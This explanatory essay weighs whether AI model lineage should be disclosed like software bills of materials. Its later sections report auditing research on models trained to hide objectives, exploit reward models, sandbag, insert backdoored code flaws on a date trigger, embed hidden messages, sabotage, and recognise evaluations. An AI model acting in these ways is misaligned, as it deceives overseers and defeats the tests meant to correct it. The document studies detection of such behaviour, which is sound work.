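# Should AI Model Lineage and Training-Data Ancestry Be Disclosed Like Software Dependencies?

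## How AI models descend from one another, and how software lists its parts

Many developers build AI models from other AI models, either by altering one that somebody else has released or by training a new one partly on text that an older one produced. Model lineage means which other models went into a model and how the developer used each of them. Training-data ancestry means where the training data came from, including which models generated any part of it. Developers of ordinary software also build on other people's work, and since 2018 the US government has been working out what a formal list of those borrowed parts should contain. Several governments and researchers now want a similar list for models.

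There are millions of models to list. Hugging Face, the largest public model hub (a site where people share models and datasets), held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely language models are related. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) counted a little over 1.5 million there in March 2025.

### Weights and training

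An AI model that writes text consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. A program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in a fixed pattern, and produces a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. With different weights, the same program gives different answers.

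The weights start out random, and training sets their values. The training program runs the model on a passage of real text and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that follows. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and nudges every weight in that direction. It repeats this across a vast amount of text. This first long stage is called pretraining, and it is the expensive part. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can simply read off from them what the model will do.

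An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, whether or not the training data and code are also public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for such models, points out that developers cannot recall weights after release and that other people can bypass the built-in safeguards with further training.

### Descent through weights

When a developer changes the weights of an existing model, the existing model is the base model and the result is a derivative model. Two models that share only a design, and were each trained from scratch, are not related in this sense.

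Fine-tuning is the simplest case. The developer loads the base model's weights and continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as a few thousand customer-service conversations. The resulting model has one parent. A variant that needs less computation leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The adapter works only with the base model, though a developer can merge the two into a single model. The *Atlas* paper found that fine-tunes of newer generative models, such as the language model Llama 3 and the image model Flux, are overwhelmingly adapters, while people who fine-tune models for classification still mostly retrain all the weights.

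Continued pretraining works like fine-tuning, but the developer trains the model on a large amount of raw text instead of a few thousand chosen examples. The text might be court rulings, or writing in a language that the base model handles badly. The weights usually change more than they do in fine-tuning, though there is no sharp line between the two.

Merging needs no training. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study that predicts a model's performance from its relatives, describes a merged model as one made by averaging several parents parameter by parameter. If a parameter is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.4. The parents must have matching layouts, and they usually share a base model. A merged model therefore has at least two parents and no training data of its own, so a record that covered only data would omit the merge.

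Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. This shrinks a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, and the model behaves almost as it did before. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025. In a sample of the most popular models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, including by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many users therefore get a model from someone other than the people who trained it.

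A model can also go through several of these steps, as when a hobbyist quantizes a merge of two fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, through 146 derivatives over five generations. The most heavily used ancestor may not be the original model. Among 143 relatives of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-7B, *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* found that the Instruct version, itself a derivative, had the most family connections.

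In all of these, numbers pass from one file to another. The copied numbers then change, but they change from a known starting point, and the resemblance to the original tends to survive. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a lineage-checking tool, counts at least ten papers since 2024 that detected descent after fine-tuning, continued pretraining, merging, quantization or pruning (deleting some of the weights).

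### Descent through outputs

A model can also acquire traits from another without copying any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a simple form of distillation in which the researchers send the teacher a set of queries, collect its responses and fine-tune the student on the query-response pairs. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this, including a customer without access to its weights.

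A richer version trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. Suppose that after "the patient was" the teacher gives "admitted" 60%, "seen" 25% and "discharged" 10%. The student gets more information per token from these probabilities than from sampled text, which would include only one of the three words. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests both forms. In the second, the student writes the passages and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token.

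Synthetic data is the wider category, covering any training data that a model generated, such as invented exam questions, rewritten web pages or imaginary conversations. Distillation aims to make the student resemble a particular teacher, but a developer who uses synthetic data may have no such aim. The developer may not know which model wrote the data, since datasets get filtered, mixed with human writing and republished under new names. Text scraped from the web also contains model output that nobody set out to collect. Longpre and colleagues saw no growth in models that use distillation as such, but a clear rise in instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They note that these two methods of shaping a model's answers often draw on a larger teacher.

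One model can have both kinds of descent. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes models that use radiology reports to classify how recent a brain bleed is. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight base on a hosted model's outputs. With 2,000 training examples, the resulting model was statistically indistinguishable from OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored 0.178 higher than its base on a 0-to-1 measure that weights each category equally. Training the same base on wholly synthetic reports did not improve it. A lineage record for the improved model that named only the base would omit the hosted model whose outputs produced the improvement.

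Hugging Face is the main hub for AI models. Its *Model Cards* documentation says that each model's description page has a field for the base model and four labels for the relationship: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. All four describe descent through weights. Developers can link training datasets in another field, but there is no label for a teacher model. This gap matters more if a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) is one of several studies of this possibility, known as subliminal learning.

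### Dependencies and the software bill of materials

Software developers have terms for code they borrow from others. For example, an imaginary program called `booking`, which a clinic uses for appointments, relies on a package called `page-server` to show web pages and another called `pdf-maker` to print letters. Both are dependencies of `booking`, meaning that it needs them to work. `pdf-maker` in turn uses a package called `unzip-lib` to open compressed files. This makes `unzip-lib` a transitive dependency of `booking`, or a dependency of a dependency. The developers of `booking` may never have heard of it.

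A dependency graph shows the four packages as dots, with an arrow from each to whatever it needs. Its main use is to follow the arrows backwards from a problem. When someone finds a security flaw in `unzip-lib`, the clinic can trace the arrows back to `booking` and see that it may be exposed. Without the graph, the clinic has to ask its supplier, who has to ask their own suppliers.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) records that graph in a form a computer can read, as a formal list of a program's components and how they relate. In May 2021 a presidential order on cybersecurity gave the US Department of Commerce 60 days to set out the minimum such a list should contain. The department responded with *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which has three parts. The first is a set of seven data fields for each component, shown below with made-up entries for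 `unzip-lib`.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who created and named the component | Northfield Tools |
| Component name | The supplier's name for it | `unzip-lib` |
| Version | The particular release | 2.4.1 |
| Other unique identifiers | A key for looking it up in databases | A standard package address |
| Dependency relationship | Which software includes it | `pdf-maker` |
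| Author of SBOM data | Who compiled the entry, not necessarily who wrote the software | The clinic's supplier |
| Timestamp | When they compiled it | 3 September 2021, 10:15 |

The second part is automation. Suppliers should produce the list in one of three common machine-readable formats, so that a customer with thousands of programs can search them all at once. The third part covers practices. Suppliers should issue a new SBOM with each new version and list at least every direct dependency, in enough detail for a reader to trace the deeper ones. They should also mark where their information is incomplete, so that readers don't confuse "this component has no dependencies" with "we don't know". Customers should tolerate honest mistakes, but not deliberate obfuscation.

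The 2021 document lets a supplier publish its list or restrict it to particular customers, provided that the terms are explicit. For software that runs on the supplier's own machines, as most commercial AI models do, it recommends only that the supplier assert that it keeps an internal SBOM and can act on it. The document created no new federal requirement. It also advises recording flaws separately, because the component list for a given version stays fixed while knowledge of flaws keeps changing, and because many flaws in a component do no harm in the finished product. A supplier can use a companion format called VEX to state, in machine-readable form, whether a known flaw affects its product.

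The dependency field is hard to carry over to models. It only has to record inclusion, as when `pdf-maker` includes `unzip-lib`. The 2021 document also mentions "derivation" or "descendancy", for a component that resembles a known one with some changes, but recording it is optional. A fine-tuned model fits that description well enough. A student fits neither relationship, because it contains no part of its teacher. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency's replacement for the 2021 list, defines a dependency as a component that another needs in order to operate, and a finished student runs without its teacher. Listing models in an ordinary SBOM would therefore capture descent through weights only loosely and miss descent through outputs.

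Proposals for an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, therefore extend the software parts list to cover models, datasets and how developers produced them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* that a model card, the usual descriptive page for a model, mainly documents behaviour and intended use, while an AIBOM puts supply-chain information into machine-readable form.

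### What disclosure could mean

Deciding whether developers should disclose a model's ancestry involves several questions. One is who receives the information: the public, the customers who build on the model, or the authorities. Another is what to disclose. Developers could name the ancestor models, the sources of the training data, or both, and the list of models could stop at the base model or include every teacher model. A third is whether disclosure should be mandatory. The G7 countries' May 2026 guidance on an "SBOM for AI" is voluntary, unlike parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). These questions can be settled separately, so a government could require a confidential filing on training data and leave the public naming of base models to custom.

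Three answers dominate the debate:

- Developers should have to keep and share a lineage record much as software suppliers list components, a position close to that of Friedman (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo co-written with Nick Leiserson that calls for AIBOMs and, CyberScoop reported, counts regulation and contract conditions among the possible routes.
- Effort should go into testing what a finished model does, because its behaviour is what causes harm and its ancestry is at best a clue to that.
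- Regulators, customers and the public should each get a different disclosure, with the most detailed and commercially sensitive parts going only to regulators.

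## The case for a required lineage record

The most detailed proposal for a required record is the June 2026 memo that Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and later at CISA, and Leiserson is a former White House official. They want suppliers of AI systems to give customers a machine-readable AIBOM, and governments to require it in stages, after suppliers and customers have agreed on its contents.

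### What the record is for

Friedman and Leiserson's first reason, which they call strategic, is that governments already treat some foreign hardware as a security risk, and models and datasets in critical systems deserve the same scrutiny. In 2023, Congress required government contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three Chinese companies. A defence bill described in GovCIO Media & Research's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* similarly directs the Pentagon to exclude "covered AI", particularly technology from foreign adversaries, from its systems. A contractor cannot reliably follow such a rule without knowing a model's lineage, because a product sold under an American company's name may be a fine-tune of a Chinese open-weight model.

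The economic reason is that buyers know much less than sellers about where a model came from. In *What's in your AI?*, a talk for the security organisation RSAC, Friedman (2026) described most organisations adopting AI as "flying blind". Well-sourced data costs developers more, but buyers who can't tell which models use it have no reason to pay more for those models. Friedman and Leiserson expect disclosure to reward careful sourcing.

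Buyers may not even know whether a model is genuine. ReversingLabs, a company that sells software-security tools, reports that in May 2026 a malicious model posing as an OpenAI release reached 244,000 downloads on Hugging Face before the site removed it. The memo's proposed integrity field, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, would let a customer check a download against the genuine release. A lineage field would have done little to help, since an impostor can copy the lineage along with the name.

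The operational reason to require lineage records is that they help organizations find affected products quickly, as in the example of the clinic and `unzip-lib`. If researchers discovered that a popular base model reveals patients' details when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the clinic could search its records for AI products built on that model. Without records, it would have to ask every supplier. Security teams had this problem in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging package. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft counts Log4Shell among the events behind the push for software transparency.

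### What it would hold

Friedman and Leiserson separate the fields they consider a workable starting point from others that are useful but harder to define or standardise.

| | Starting point | Harder to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and identifiers; fingerprint; licence; supplier; original developer; model lineage; links to documentation | Role in the system |
| Dataset | Name, version or date, and location; fingerprint; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; links to documentation | Underlying sources; parent datasets; country of origin; processing history |

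They put model lineage in the starting set and call it "critical for tracing newly identified risks or inherited characteristics". They define it as the model or models from which another model derives, and the difficulties they mention, such as merging and extensive retraining, mostly concern weights. They don't discuss distillation, so a developer could reasonably read the definition as excluding a teacher model. The teacher might instead appear under the dataset's underlying sources, which cover how the data was generated, but that field is in the harder set. A record limited to the starting set could therefore entirely omit a model whose outputs were used for training.

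They also insist that an AIBOM include or accompany a full SBOM. A model runs inside ordinary software that passes it prompts, connects it to tools and handles its answers, and attackers can target any of that software. ReversingLabs reports that in March 2026, two releases of the LiteLLM package contained malicious code. The attack reached Mercor, an AI training-data company, and exposed training data, after which Meta suspended work with Mercor. An SBOM could have helped people find the affected releases, but a list of ancestor models would not have. Some specialists would drop the separate AIBOM. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* quotes Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd as favouring the inclusion of AI dependencies in ordinary SBOMs.

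In the G7 guidance, too, the AI fields supplement the general SBOM fields, Morgan Lewis notes. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the guidance's 48 "minimum elements" don't amount to a minimum. The elements are voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes the list as open to expansion. Some entries, such as "security controls", have no agreed boundaries, so one supplier could write a sentence and another a hundred pages. A customer couldn't compare the two automatically, and a contract that required the field would be hard to enforce. Friedman and Leiserson credit broad outside participation for the software industry's acceptance of SBOMs, and they fault the G7 for drawing up its list without it.

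### From an internal inventory to a legal requirement

In CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, Friedman says, "No one's providing the data, so no one's asking for it." The lack of demand also discourages supply, so the memo proposes working on both together.

On the supply side, model developers, cloud companies, security researchers, government agencies and customers would agree on a short list of fields. They would use the two SBOM formats that already have AI extensions, SPDX and CycloneDX. Friedman and Leiserson set four tests for the list: it should build on existing bills of materials, suppliers should be able to get the data, the data should help them respond to security threats, and companies should fill in the fields the same way.

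Governments and large customers could start immediately by requiring each supplier to keep an internal inventory of its components. The payment card industry already requires this for software, without prescribing a format. The supplier would then have to tell customers whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product and answer questions about particular components. A European company, for example, might ask whether the supplier trained on data collected outside any privacy regime. The customer might accept a signed assurance or an outside assessment without seeing the full inventory. The law on false claims and breach of contract would give the supplier some reason to be truthful.

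Friedman and Leiserson don't think an internal inventory is enough in the long run, because customers would still have to question every supplier whenever a threat emerged. Their model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum fields and then 180 days to require an AIBOM in procurement contracts, so a binding requirement would come about two years after enactment.

Some legislators would move faster. Also in June 2026, Representative Bynum (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed barring the Pentagon from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submits a machine-readable bill of materials. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The mandatory fields closely match the memo's, with the addition of hardware, access permissions and performance metrics. They include model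 lineage and data lineage, but the amendment defines neither term. Friedman and Leiserson advise against writing specific fields into law, which is roughly what this amendment would do. The amendment does not appear in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments to the defence bill, but the list has no entry for number 43 and may be incomplete.

### The safety argument

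Friedman and Leiserson write mainly about cybersecurity, where the usual problem is a listed component that turns out to be flawed. Research on subliminal learning supports a different argument, about traits that nobody knows a model has:

1. A model can pass traits to another model through data that it generates. Experiments that train students on teachers' outputs test this, and experiments that vary how closely student and teacher are related show how widely it applies.
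2. Inspecting the data can miss those traits. The relevant evidence is how well filters, human readers and other models can spot a trait in the training data before anyone uses it.
3. Testing the finished model can miss them too. This depends on how often behavioural tests, and examinations of a model's internal workings, find a trait that researchers have deliberately hidden.
4. Knowing a model's ancestors would help evaluators find what these checks miss. Attempts to trace a flaw from one model to its descendants bear on this, as does the experience of companies that already use SBOMs.
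5. Evaluators can't reliably learn the ancestry unless developers have to disclose it. The evidence here is how much ancestry developers publish voluntarily, how much a provenance test (a statistical test of descent, run on the models themselves) can recover, and why developers stay silent.

If all five premises hold, evaluators need a record of each model's origins, and developers should have to provide one. The first three show only that other checks have gaps. Someone could accept those three and still doubt that a list of names would fill the gaps, so the case for a requirement also depends on the last two.

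To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a teacher model favours one manufacturer's drugs, and a developer trains a student model on the teacher's solutions to maths problems. The solutions never mention medicine, and the developer tests the student only on maths. If researchers later discover the teacher's bias, an evaluator with a lineage record would know to ask the student about drugs. An evaluator without one would have to think of doing so independently. The record is much less useful until someone discovers the bias, because the teacher's name alone doesn't suggest what to test. It mostly helps evaluators use what others have already learned about related models.

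The first three premises also concern what *can* happen. How much a government should impose on developers depends on how often it happens in ordinary training, which is harder to measure.

A related proposal would involve the government directly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This disclosure would overlap with a lineage record wherever one model generates another's training data.

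### Few base models, shared failures

Another argument for lineage records is that many products are built on a few base models, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 known derivatives. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If every employer uses the same screening model, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. A lineage record would let a bank see that its two fraud detectors are derived from the same model, or let a regulator see how much of an industry depends on one model.

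This argument assumes that related models fail together more often than unrelated ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on the other, it was 42%, against 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate, and sharing an architecture, which is only a rough stand-in for ancestry, added 7.6.

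*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closer to isolating ancestry. It trained two judges (models that grade other models' answers) from the same Qwen base by the same method, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added about a tenth of what an independent one would have. This is only one pair of models, but *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar gap among 17 models that answer questions about images (0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families).

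Other studies found that family made little or no difference:

- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked models for rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike.
- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.
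- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often correlated errors led two models to misjudge the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced this from 4.6% to 4.3% of false claims by one method, and from 4.9% to 3.8% by another.

Models from the largest developers also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architectures as possible causes. More accurate models also tend to share more errors. On Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points.

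Using a range of models may therefore protect people less than the monoculture argument implies. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is error. Voting among models has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

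Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that how much of this counts as excess agreement depends partly on which models and questions researchers include and on what they expect independent models to do. For example, unrelated models fail together on hard questions.

Lineage seems most informative about close relatives. Two Llama models, one of them an image-reading version based on a text-only relative, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time in Kim and colleagues' data. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing. That pair is a good argument for disclosure, but a record showing no common ancestor wouldn't establish that two models are independent. A customer who needs an independent second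 opinion would still need to compare the models' errors directly.

These studies also measure ordinary mistakes. A backdoor planted in one base model is unlikely to appear by coincidence in an unrelated one, so lineage should matter more for tracing specific flaws than for predicting wrong answers on exams.

### Cost and immaturity

Supporters of a record admit fairly openly that it isn't ready. Friedman told CyberScoop that the worry was a "fire, ready, aim" situation in which companies all produce slightly different records. Leiserson, in an interview with ReversingLabs, asked policymakers not to demand an AIBOM "tomorrow", "because we don't know what that means". The memo doesn't estimate what a good record would cost, but it warns that unclear requirements could raise costs, slow the adoption of AI and make companies collect data of little security value.

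It is also unclear who would organise the work. CISA brought the software industry together over SBOMs, but it has since lost hundreds of experts, including Friedman, and no other federal agency has taken over. Friedman would like an independent organisation to step in, and has suggested the Institute for Security and Technology if none does soon.

Automation could reduce the work of producing these records. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) describes a free tool from the software-security community that generates AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) report that their automated system cut manual oversight by 63%. They tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a controlled setting where the software had access to everything it needed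 to record. A company that buys a language model can't observe how someone else trained it. Radanliev and colleagues also acknowledge that SBOM generators often give different results for the same software, and that people can falsify records without a digital signature.

Even an accurate record has limited uses. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), who propose a system for producing security evidence about models, say that SBOMs and model cards rarely provide such evidence that others can verify. Friedman and Leiserson agree that an AIBOM can't capture how a system behaves at a given moment, especially when it uses outside tools and data.

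Friedman and Leiserson's most damaging concession is that they expect the training-data and lineage fields to be empty for many of the most widely used models, because many of the largest commercial developers treat that information as a trade secret. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark them as "known unknowns", hoping that visible gaps and pressure from customers will change what developers disclose. A marked gap might give a buyer a reason to choose another product, but it is less useful to an evaluator looking for inherited traits, who needs the ancestor's name to know what to test.

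## The case for testing models instead of tracing their ancestry

If the lineage fields will be empty for many of the most widely used models, a regulator could skip them and examine the models directly. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs to know whether it gives dangerous advice, regardless of which older models went into it. The regulator would set a standard of behaviour, have an independent tester check the version on sale, and require a new test after any substantial change.

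Much of the support for this view comes from people who hold a more qualified version of it. Researchers who build audits often use training records, and some prominent critics of disclosure laws want better ones.

### What a list of ancestors leaves out

A lineage entry shows only that a model could have inherited a trait. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half of the models on conversations in which a version of Anthropic's Claude acted out the behaviour. A lineage record would name the same base model and teacher for all 28 of these. They behave differently because the researchers gave Claude different instructions, which a list of ancestors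 would not include.

Later training can also remove an inherited trait, or fail to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. Further training on a single correct answer restored those models' full performance. But in an experiment described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models kept doing so after standard safety training. Testing can show whether a descendant kept a trait, which a lineage record can't, but a tester would have to try the right year to find flaws like these.

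### Box-ticking and cost

Another objection is that companies would fill in the record and change nothing else. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three ways in which laws on training-data disclosure fall short:

- The required information may not serve the law's purpose. California makes developers post a high-level summary of their datasets, but someone who wants to check whether a developer used their personal data needs some form of access to the data itself.
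- Regulators may be unable to check what companies write. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to verify a description of training data from the finished model alone, and suggest that enforcement may depend on complaints from data workers, vendors and consumers.
- Companies may comply without changing how they build models, and most people may find the disclosures useless.

A lineage rule could fail in all three ways. The US government made a similar complaint about compliance work when it withdrew its attestation rules for software suppliers. But Shen and colleagues want disclosure that is "effective rather than merely symbolic" and recommend matching each requirement to a stated goal. Their criticism is therefore more useful for drafting a lineage rule than for rejecting one. Mandatory tests can also become a formality, since a developer who knows the questions can train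 a model to pass them.

The cost argument is about small developers. *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, an essay attacking earlier NTIA proposals, objects to "completely unnecessary fixed costs" for startups that adapt existing models, and predicts that they would entrench a few large companies. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over millions of customers, while a volunteer who merges two models at home has no revenue to cover compliance costs.

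That is a reasonable objection to making volunteers document every dataset behind a model they downloaded, but a weak one to having them name the model, which takes a minute. Testing takes far longer. In the final round of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the auditors had 240 person-hours to examine five models, and Hugging Face holds more than three million. To spare volunteers that work, a regulator would have to pay for the tests or exempt most models.

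### The 2025 auditing experiment

Outcome-based regulation depends on auditors being able to find traits that nobody has told them about. In the best-known trial of this kind of audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate it.

The aim involved reward models. Developers often use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers during training, and adjust the chatbot to score higher. If the reward model has quirks, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did this deliberately and hid it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and described the three stages of the original training:

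1. Marks and colleagues trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for movie recommendations at the end of an answer. The documents looked like ordinary reading material, not conversations.
2. They trained it to act on the quirks, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.
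3. They trained it to resist questions designed to make it reveal the aim.

The researchers left five quirks out of the second stage. The rebuilt model exploited those five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

None of the four teams knew the aim at the start. The three that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data all found it. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. The experiment alone can't establish that, because the fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data, and it was only one team.

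Even if the data made the difference, the result doesn't directly support a lineage record. The training data contained documents that openly described the quirks, so an auditor could find them by searching it. A lineage record would have supplied the dataset's name, which is useful only if the auditor can get the dataset. Data can also be uninformative. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, found that seeing the training data was among the most useful single aids to an auditor, but that data from a subliminal-learning experiment looked harmless. In such a case, the name of the teacher model that generated the data could be more useful than the data itself.

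### Later audits

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the aim of the Marks model in 13% of attempts, and that it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

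Interpretability might eventually make the training data unnecessary. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that trains Claude to translate into words its activations, the numbers inside the model as it works. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that agents with this tool won the auditing game 12–15% of the time without training data, four to five times as often as agents without the tool. When the data was available, a plain keyword search found the aim in seconds.

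*AuditBench* covers more behaviours. An AI investigator talks to each model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned to hide the behaviour. The gain depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. When they had taught the behaviour with example conversations and then penalised the model for admitting to it, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

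*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 59% on the same benchmark, barely above that best tool. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own. The adapter often gets a new fine-tune of the same base to describe behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data. With the adapter, the rebuilt Marks model described 16 of the 52 quirks, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim behind them.

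Every *AuditBench* model is hiding something, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. That matters to a regulator, who would presumably test many harmless models. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gave auditors five models, two of which were hiding abilities and three of which were harmless. The auditors first classified only one correctly, missing one of the deceptive models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After they were allowed to train the models, they got two right. Further training raised the scores of both deceptive models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless ones too. It therefore removed the problem more reliably than it identified the deceptive models, which might be enough for a developer who only wants a safe product.

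Auditors have done much better when the model isn't trying to hide. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one saboteur, because averaging obscured clear evidence from individual conversations. Each model was either the same internal version of Claude or a fine-tune of it, so knowing their common ancestor would not have helped to tell them apart.

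### Traits that appear only under rare conditions

A behavioural test covers only the inputs the tester tries. If a trait appears on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a trait that appears once in 100,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests would all miss it. The trait would appear about ten times a day in a service that handled a million similar prompts daily.

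Random sampling is also the favourable case, because its test prompts resemble real use, and test prompts often don't. If a trait depends on a particular customer, date or phrase that none of the test prompts contain, running more of the same prompts won't reveal it. In one of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the model adds hidden messages to its output only when it interprets its task as generating training data for another model. A regulator who tests models the way ordinary customers use them would never see this, but it could affect any student trained on the output. Distillation experiments have also passed conditional traits from teacher to student.

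Models can also sometimes recognise a test. Dubach reports that Anthropic, using a method for reading Claude's activations, found signs that the model suspected an evaluation in 26% of transcripts from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the test. In its report, DeepMind suggests building test scenarios that are hard to distinguish from real use, but accepts that this would not catch a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

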